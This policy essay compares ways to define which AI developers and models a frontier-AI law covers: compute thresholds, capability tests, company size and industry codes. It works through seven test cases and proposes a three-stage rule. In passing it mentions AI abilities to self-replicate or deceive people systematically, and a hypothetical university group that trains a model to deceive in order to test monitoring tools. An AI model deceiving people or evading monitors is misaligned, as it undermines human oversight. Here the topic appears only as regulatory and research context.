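Some campaigners would define the banned technology by its result, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects that such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, and that nobody would then be left to enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work.)

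The lawyer would ban measurable steps toward the outcome, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. EU data protection law already does something similar by letting a regulator fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen anything. The lawyer would also impose strict liability, so a company would be responsible even if it had intended no harm and taken care.

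The timing argument works against a definition that requires actual extinction, but it goes too far against one that says "could lead to". An official could decide in advance that a system was capable of causing a disaster, much as a safety inspector condemns a bridge that is still standing. But the official would lack proof, because there is no accepted test for the ability to disempower humanity. A company could therefore dispute any finding, and a court would have little to judge by. The bill's ban on systems with that ability has this problem.

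The lawyer argues that ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague definitions because society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but that companies look for exactly where a rule stops applying. The post compares AI developers to multinationals that follow the letter of tax law while paying far less than it was meant to collect, and argues that a ban companies avoid 80% of the time would be unacceptable.

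The post offers nuclear controls as the model, citing limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Those figures come from inspection benchmarks and export guidelines, not bans, but they show how much a clear number helps inspectors. They also count against the post's low opinion of compute limits, which it treats as the blunt measure policymakers will choose if no one gives them a better one. Counting training operations is much closer to weighing plutonium than testing a model for systematic deception is.

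*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and defines its scope with both a number and a description.

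| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and officials monitor it |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The limits are far below those in current law. The 16,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach 10^24 operations in under two days and 10^22 in about 26 minutes. A single chip of the same type would take more than nine months to reach 10^22, so students and hobbyists could do some training without approval, but a university laboratory with 100 chips would need approval for a three-day run. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider setting a limit too high a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations,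 four times their higher limit.

The same draft would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much after two years as a run 36 times larger does now, and the compute limit would lose its meaning even if nobody broke it. The research ban would support the limit by slowing that improvement, and the limit would restrict what anyone could do with a discovery made in secret.

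The coalition would also enforce each half differently. For training, it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners use them for. For research, it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources. These are much less certain, because an idea for a better training method can fit on one page, while chips are expensive and come from a small number of factories.

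The research ban raises the problem of definition again. Scher and colleagues describe it as narrow, but a method that trains a plant disease model with half the usual data might also help someone train a much larger model. An official would have to judge where a line of research was heading before anyone knew. That may be acceptable in an emergency treaty whose supporters would rather stop some harmless work than miss a fatal discovery, but it would be a poor basis for ordinary reporting duties. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that changes in AI methods could make the agreement less effective.

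### Covering companies

A rule that applies to companies doesn't require measuring any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended this approach in 2025, with sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They expected five to ten American companies to be at the frontier. Legislators can follow a list that short, and it changes less often than models or training methods do.

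Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug company develops a product over many years, and what the company does after release does not usually make the product riskier. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so American law regulates many banks according to features of the institution, such as size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models after release and a failure in one of their systems can spread to others.

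Some risks do not come from a model at all. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Other risks come from combining models. A company could own a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that has studied them. A rule that examined each model separately could miss any danger in letting the two work together.

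Covering the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Weitzel found models easier to define than systems, but developers adjust a model's weights constantly. California requires a report on each new frontier model, so someone has to decide when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on the new abilities and dangerous tendencies found in any of its models, and between those reports if it made a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

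They also preferred this to regulating how people use AI. Their main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required those who used AI in "consequential" decisions, such as hiring, to write risk plans. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

The spending test is also hard to define. The sample wording counts only spending on models trained on large, varied data, with the aim of reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Suppose a technology company spends $3 billion on a laboratory that works on advertising, robots and a general language model, all sharing chips and staff. Whether it passes $1 billion would depend on how its accountants divided the shared costs. Counting all AI spending would be simpler but could cover a carmaker that trained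 only driving software.

The $1 billion threshold is also high relative to the cost of training. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, a company could pay for six such runs in a year and stay below the threshold, with $160 million left for everything else. Ball and Ramakrishnan meant the number only as an illustration, and a legislature could lower it.

The state laws already apply part of the idea by reserving their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a similar hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. In their version, a model brings a company under the law, and the duties then apply to the company's conduct more broadly.

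A company can avoid the state version's heavier duties by keeping every training run below 10^26 operations, because those duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and the revenue tests. Applying them to any company that met either an AI revenue test or a research spending test would close that gap without changing the compute figure.

Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff and, roughly, to how many people use its products, but a poor guide to what the company can build. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and had nothing to sell would count as small under the state laws, as would a developer that gave its models away. The state tests also use the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 would have only the lighter duties until 2028. A test based on research spending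 would apply sooner if it included planned spending.

LawAI's article on compute thresholds favors starting with training compute rather than company size, because compute relates to the model that might cause harm. A regulator cannot tell from a company's budget which of the company's projects to examine. This advantage matters when the regulator has few staff, but it depends on the link between compute and capability, which has weakened since LawAI made the argument. A regulator could also use both measures, with company size determining who must report and training compute helping the regulator decide which reports to read first.

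Companies might try to escape a size rule by dividing themselves, for example by putting their research into four subsidiaries that each spent $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long experience with this. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts, treat linked firms as a single employer, or combine the assets of related companies in bankruptcy. With so few developers at the frontier, a sudden split would also be easy to notice.

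Their answer is less convincing for real partnerships. Three companies could each own a third of a laboratory and share its costs, with none of them in control. Each might spend less than $1 billion, and the laboratory might report little spending if its owners supplied the chips. A law could address this by attributing a laboratory's full spending to anyone with a large minority stake. The foreign investment rules similarly look through an investor to owners with 25% of its votes.

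A small company with a dangerous model is the hardest case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to it. If powerful abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a size rule would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a separate company-based rule might work while there were still few enough of these companies to manage. Beyond that point, strict controls on possessing models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. The two would also spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using the most advanced AI for defense.

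How much a regulator could do about such a company depends on whether it publishes its model. If the company releases the weights, officials can download and test the model without a report from the company, though by then other people will have copies too. If it keeps the model private, a rule based on company size gives officials no reason to ask about it.

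## Which cases does each approach catch, miss or wrongly include?

A rule based on company size misses a small company with a dangerous private model, but a test of the model's abilities would cover it. In other cases, the size rule covers a company that the ability test misses. To compare the approaches, suppose a legislature wants to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI and is choosing between four scope rules.

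- The code rule covers establishments in 541715 (research in the physical, engineering and life sciences) and 513210 (software publishers). NAICS applies only in North America, so regulators give a foreign site the code it would have there.
- The compute rule covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's SB 53 does.
- The capability rule covers a model that matches the best models of a year earlier on a general index of benchmarks, or that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen.
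- The size rule covers any organization that trains AI models and, with its affiliates, either took in more than $500 million last year or plans to spend more than $1 billion on AI research this year.

Three of the seven test cases are real: Google DeepMind, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The other four are invented. A bank's AI team, based at its head office, trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations for the bank's own staff. A 20-person startup sells dentists scheduling software that uses a small model to predict missed appointments. A university group downloads a strong open model and trains it to deceive people, to test whether monitoring tools detect the deception. A 30-person software company uses about 7 × 10^20 operations to train a small model on a frontier model's answers, and the small model comes close to the frontier model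 at some dangerous tasks.

In the table, "caught" and "left out" are correct results, while "missed" and "wrongly included" are mistakes.

| Case | Code as written | Code read by purpose | Compute above 10^26 | Capability | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Caught, if the law goes by site | Caught | Unknown from outside | Caught | Caught |
| DeepSeek | Caught | Caught | Missed | Probably caught | Missed in 2025, probably caught now |
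| Bank with its own frontier model | Missed | Arguable | Caught | Caught, if someone tests it | Caught |
| 20-person startup | Wrongly included | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| University safety group | Usually left out | Left out | Left out | Wrongly included | Wrongly included at a large university |
| ESM3 | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Missed by a test for novices | Probably missed |
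| Distilled model | Caught | Caught, if officials know what it can do | Missed | Caught, if someone tests it | Missed |

### Laboratories inside other businesses

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The code rule covers the laboratory only because it classifies each site separately. If the law applied to "companies" and regulators classified each one by its main business, the rule would miss Alphabet. A purposive reading solves this fairly easily, because the laboratory's staff do research regardless of who owns it.

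The result under a compute threshold is uncertain because Google does not publish its training compute totals. An outside list from May 2026 had no Google model above 10^26 operations, but the estimates in such lists can be wrong by a large factor. A regulator would have to get the totals from Google.

DeepSeek is a harder case for almost every rule. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Its registered name includes "Basic Technology Research", and it would fit code 541715 well. If Liang had kept the same researchers in the fund's office, the site would probably have counted as finance, and only a purposive reading would have covered them.

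*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its V4 models, gives enough detail to estimate their compute. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its design uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the American threshold and 3% below the EU's, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning would push the model past the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 3.2 × 10^26, which would put V4-Pro far above the American threshold. DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash activates many fewer parameters than V4-Pro, yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model (the model before fine-tuning) performs about as well.

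The size rule would probably have missed DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released its R1 reasoning model. It had no outside investors then, and a company that gives its models away has little revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using ordinary measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can also look small by headcount.

Whether an AI safety law covered DeepSeek might even have depended on the hedge fund, High-Flyer. If Liang controlled both businesses, the fund's income would count toward the $500 million threshold. High-Flyer managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and a typical 2% fee on that would bring in $200 million, so the rest would have to come from its share of trading profits. DeepSeek could therefore have moved in and out of the law's scope as those profits rose and fell.

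DeepSeek has since raised more than $7.4 billion in its first round of outside funding, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It probably now meets the $1 billion spending test, about a year and a half after releasing R1.

The code rule misses the bank because its AI team shares a building with bankers and so is classified under banking. A regulator could call the team's work research "in substance", but the bank could fairly reply that banking is not one of the two industries the legislature listed.

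The compute rule easily covers the bank, though the bank's resulting duties are less clear. New York's amended RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a bank that used its model only in-house might argue that it had never deployed one. But according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), large developers must also send the regulator summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so the state would still learn about the model.

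The size rule covers a bank with $20 billion in revenue because of that revenue, whether its model can plan a cyberattack or only flags odd card payments. Counting only AI revenue and AI spending would exempt the bank with the payments model, but it could also exempt the one with the frontier model. Training that model would cost about $280 million in computing at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, well below $1 billion.

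### The startup and the university

Interpreting the rule by its purpose works best for the dental startup. The code rule as written covers all software publishers, but a regulator could excuse the startup in one sentence. Until then, the startup has to find out about the law and decide whether to rely on its own view of the law's purpose. The regulator could reduce that burden by publishing guidance that excuses whole classes of firms.

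Universities usually carry an education code, so the code rule leaves out the safety group if it works on campus but might include it if it rents a separate office nearby. The capability rule includes the group in either place, because the model it trained to deceive is still about as capable as the open model it started from. Including the group is a mistake, since anyone can download the original and the group keeps its own version private. Exempting modified open models would fix this, but it would also exempt a company that made an open model much more dangerous.

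The size rule would cover the group at any university with more than $500 million in revenue. New York avoids this by exempting its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with a public-private research partnership called Empire AI. Cooley notes that California has no such exemption, though its threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes nearly all academic work.

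### A protein model and a distilled one

*ESM3*, a post by the model's developers on the site of Biohub, a biomedical research organization, reports that the model has 98 billion parameters and was trained with more than 10^24 operations. The developers made 96 of its designs for fluorescent proteins in a laboratory. They chose a dim one that was unlike any known protein, had ESM3 continue from it, and made another 96. The best of these glows about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matches the closest known fluorescent protein.

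The experiment shows that ESM3 can design working proteins far from those in nature. It doesn't show whether the same skill would help someone design a toxin, and that uncertainty is a good reason for a regulator to want to know about the model. The developers have promised to evaluate their models' risks before release.

Almost every rule misses ESM3. The title of industry code 541715 excludes biotechnology, and a regulator could hardly use the law's purpose to override that exclusion. ESM3's training used about a hundredth of the compute threshold, and a model specialized in proteins might not count as a "foundation model" at any size. The capability rule covers models that help novices, but ESM3's users need to know which protein features to request and have a laboratory to make the proteins.

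President Biden's 2023 order set a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and ESM3's training used ten times that many. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one protein model at six times the limit and more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of it. Training compute in the field had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so a model at a tenth of the limit could have a successor above it about a year later.

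At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure about biological thresholds, partly because so many developers could reach them. They distinguished single-task tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. The single-task tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on good data. A threshold might suit the biological language models, but Heim and Koessler found little research on how those models improve with compute. ESM3's developers report that larger versions solved harder design problems, which is some evidence for a threshold on such models.

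The word "primarily" is another weak point. ESM3 was also trained on protein structures and functions, so its developers could have disputed whether it was mainly a sequence model. A company could raise its limit from 10^23 to 10^26 by mixing enough ordinary text into the training data.

New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The legislature removed that clause in March 2026. It would not have covered the software company in this example, which needed about $1,000 worth of computing, while $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A limit low enough to include the company would also include a great many hobbyists.

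The code rule covers the company only because it covers all software publishers. To exempt the harmless ones, a regulator would need to know which models were strong, and would therefore have to run the capability test that the code was supposed to replace.

### What each rule costs to apply

The four rules differ on all three criteria that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests for comparing thresholds: when someone can know the answer, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

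| Rule | Who must know what | When | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Each site must know its main activity; under a purposive reading, officials must also know what its staff really do | Before any training | A court's view of the code and the law's purpose |
| Compute | The developer must know its chips, running time and tokens at every stage | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Chip records and cloud bills |
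| Capability | Testers must know what the finished model can do when they push it | After training, and sometimes after release | More tests, once both sides agree which ones count |
| Company size | Accountants must know the revenue of every affiliate and the share of spending that is AI research | At the start of each year | Audited accounts, and a judgment on shared costs |

An industry code is easy to look up, but a dispute over whether it applies can be hard to settle. Even a measurable definition can end up in court. In 2010 the US Energy Department defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that nothing above 1 horsepower was small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its reading, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* expects the department's argument to be harder to win today. Both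 sides in that case agreed on what a horsepower was, whereas a dispute over whether a bank's AI team belongs to the research industry would have no common unit of measurement.

Disputes over compute are easier to settle if records exist and someone can see them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that governments rely on totals that companies report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check that a total is right, that a company has disclosed every run, or that it has not split one run across several reports.

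Letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them has already caused problems in New York. *The California Report* cites research on an earlier AI law there that found widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell which ones were breaking the law and which were not covered by it. The amended RAISE Act partly addresses this by having the regulator publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a rival or a journalist can notice who is missing.

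Under the capability rule, a developer may learn only after release that the law covers its model. By then it is too late to take more care with the training data.

### A rule in three stages

Since the four rules make different mistakes, a legislature could apply several in sequence, as the toxics inventory does with industry, quantity and a power to name individual facilities. For AI, the stages might be:

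1. **Registration.** Any organization that uses more than 10^23 operations in a year to train or modify models files a one-page form. It states the largest training total, any bigger runs it plans, whether the data were mostly biological, and whether a model learned from another company's model. Industry codes decide only who gets a reminder.
2. **Duties.** A developer must test its models, report the results and any serious incidents, and protect its models from theft if one of them took more than 10^25 operations in total, or if the developer and its affiliates spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Small modifications of someone else's model do not count.
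3. **Designation.** The regulator can apply the same duties to any other model because of its test results, its number of users, its training data or its origin in a stronger model. The regulator must publish its reasons and let the developer reply.

The duties stage of the rule here uses "or" between its tests because missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than including a harmless one. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also had "or" between its compute and performance tests, so it could cover strong models that needed little compute. *Legal Considerations* points out that the final version, which had "and" between compute and cost, would have stopped covering models once they became cheap to train. Using "or" means the rule can also cover startups, since one can reach 10^25 operations for about $14 million. The duties should therefore start with testing and reporting, and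 stronger safeguards should depend on the results.

Published work supports layers of this kind. *The California Report* would use training compute, if at all, as an easily applied first filter, and agrees with other researchers that no single threshold is adequate for every AI system. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models and with user numbers to find the most widely used. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this in practice. When the Commission considers designating a model, it can look at the model's size, data, energy use, benchmark scores and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that the numerical criteria miss.

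One argument against layers is that each one gives companies another figure to track. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies. However, the paper's example of a proxy that failed is pre-training compute.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials adopted training compute because it was easy to measure, and so defined the frontier by what goes into a model instead of what the model does in use. Its example is a January 2025 US framework on the spread of AI technology, which sorted countries into tiers but still relied mainly on training compute to decide which models faced restrictions.

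That criticism fits the duties stage above, at least for companies that spend less than $1 billion. It applies less to designation, which can be based on tests and use. But the regulator can designate only models it knows about, and it would get much of that knowledge from a register that also has a compute cutoff.

Congress should expressly grant the power to designate models and let the agency use it by individual order, because changing an ordinary federal rule can take from several months to several years. The power should also include a way for a model to leave the designated category, for example when regulators understand it well enough. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar arrangement in US chemicals law, which treats a substance as "new" until it appears on an official list.

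### The seven cases again

| Case | Result under the three stages | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Duties, through Alphabet's spending | Little |
| DeepSeek | Duties now, probably through spending; in January 2025, registration only | A foreign company may not file |
| Bank with its own frontier model | Duties, through compute | The bank may not realize that an AI law applies to it |
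| 20-person startup | Nothing beyond a possible reminder | Little |
| University safety group | Registration only if it uses more than 10^23 operations | Large academic projects have a form to file |
| ESM3 | Registration, then possible designation | The regulator needs biologists who can judge it |
| Distilled model | Nothing, unless the regulator hears of it | The regulator may never hear of it |

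The combined rule exempts the startup and covers the bank without stretching the meaning of any industry code. It works less well for DeepSeek's R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took fewer than 10^25 operations, so when the model was released, DeepSeek would only have had to file a form, and it might not have done so. Officials could have downloaded the model, tested it and designated it within weeks, but DeepSeek had already published the weights, and designation would not have recalled the copies.

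ESM3 would appear on the register with a note that its training data were mostly biological. Many single-task tools would not appear, because they can need far less than 10^23 operations. Lowering the limit for biology would bring in many more academic laboratories, and there is too little evidence about how such tools improve with compute to set a new limit.

The distilled model remains the clearest failure. The company that owns the larger model may be the first to notice the copying. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had set up thousands of fake accounts and collected millions of Claude conversations to train its own models. If developers covered by the rules had to report such copying, the regulator would have a lead to investigate. Reporting would not help when the larger model is open, because a company can run it on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes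 without anyone else seeing.
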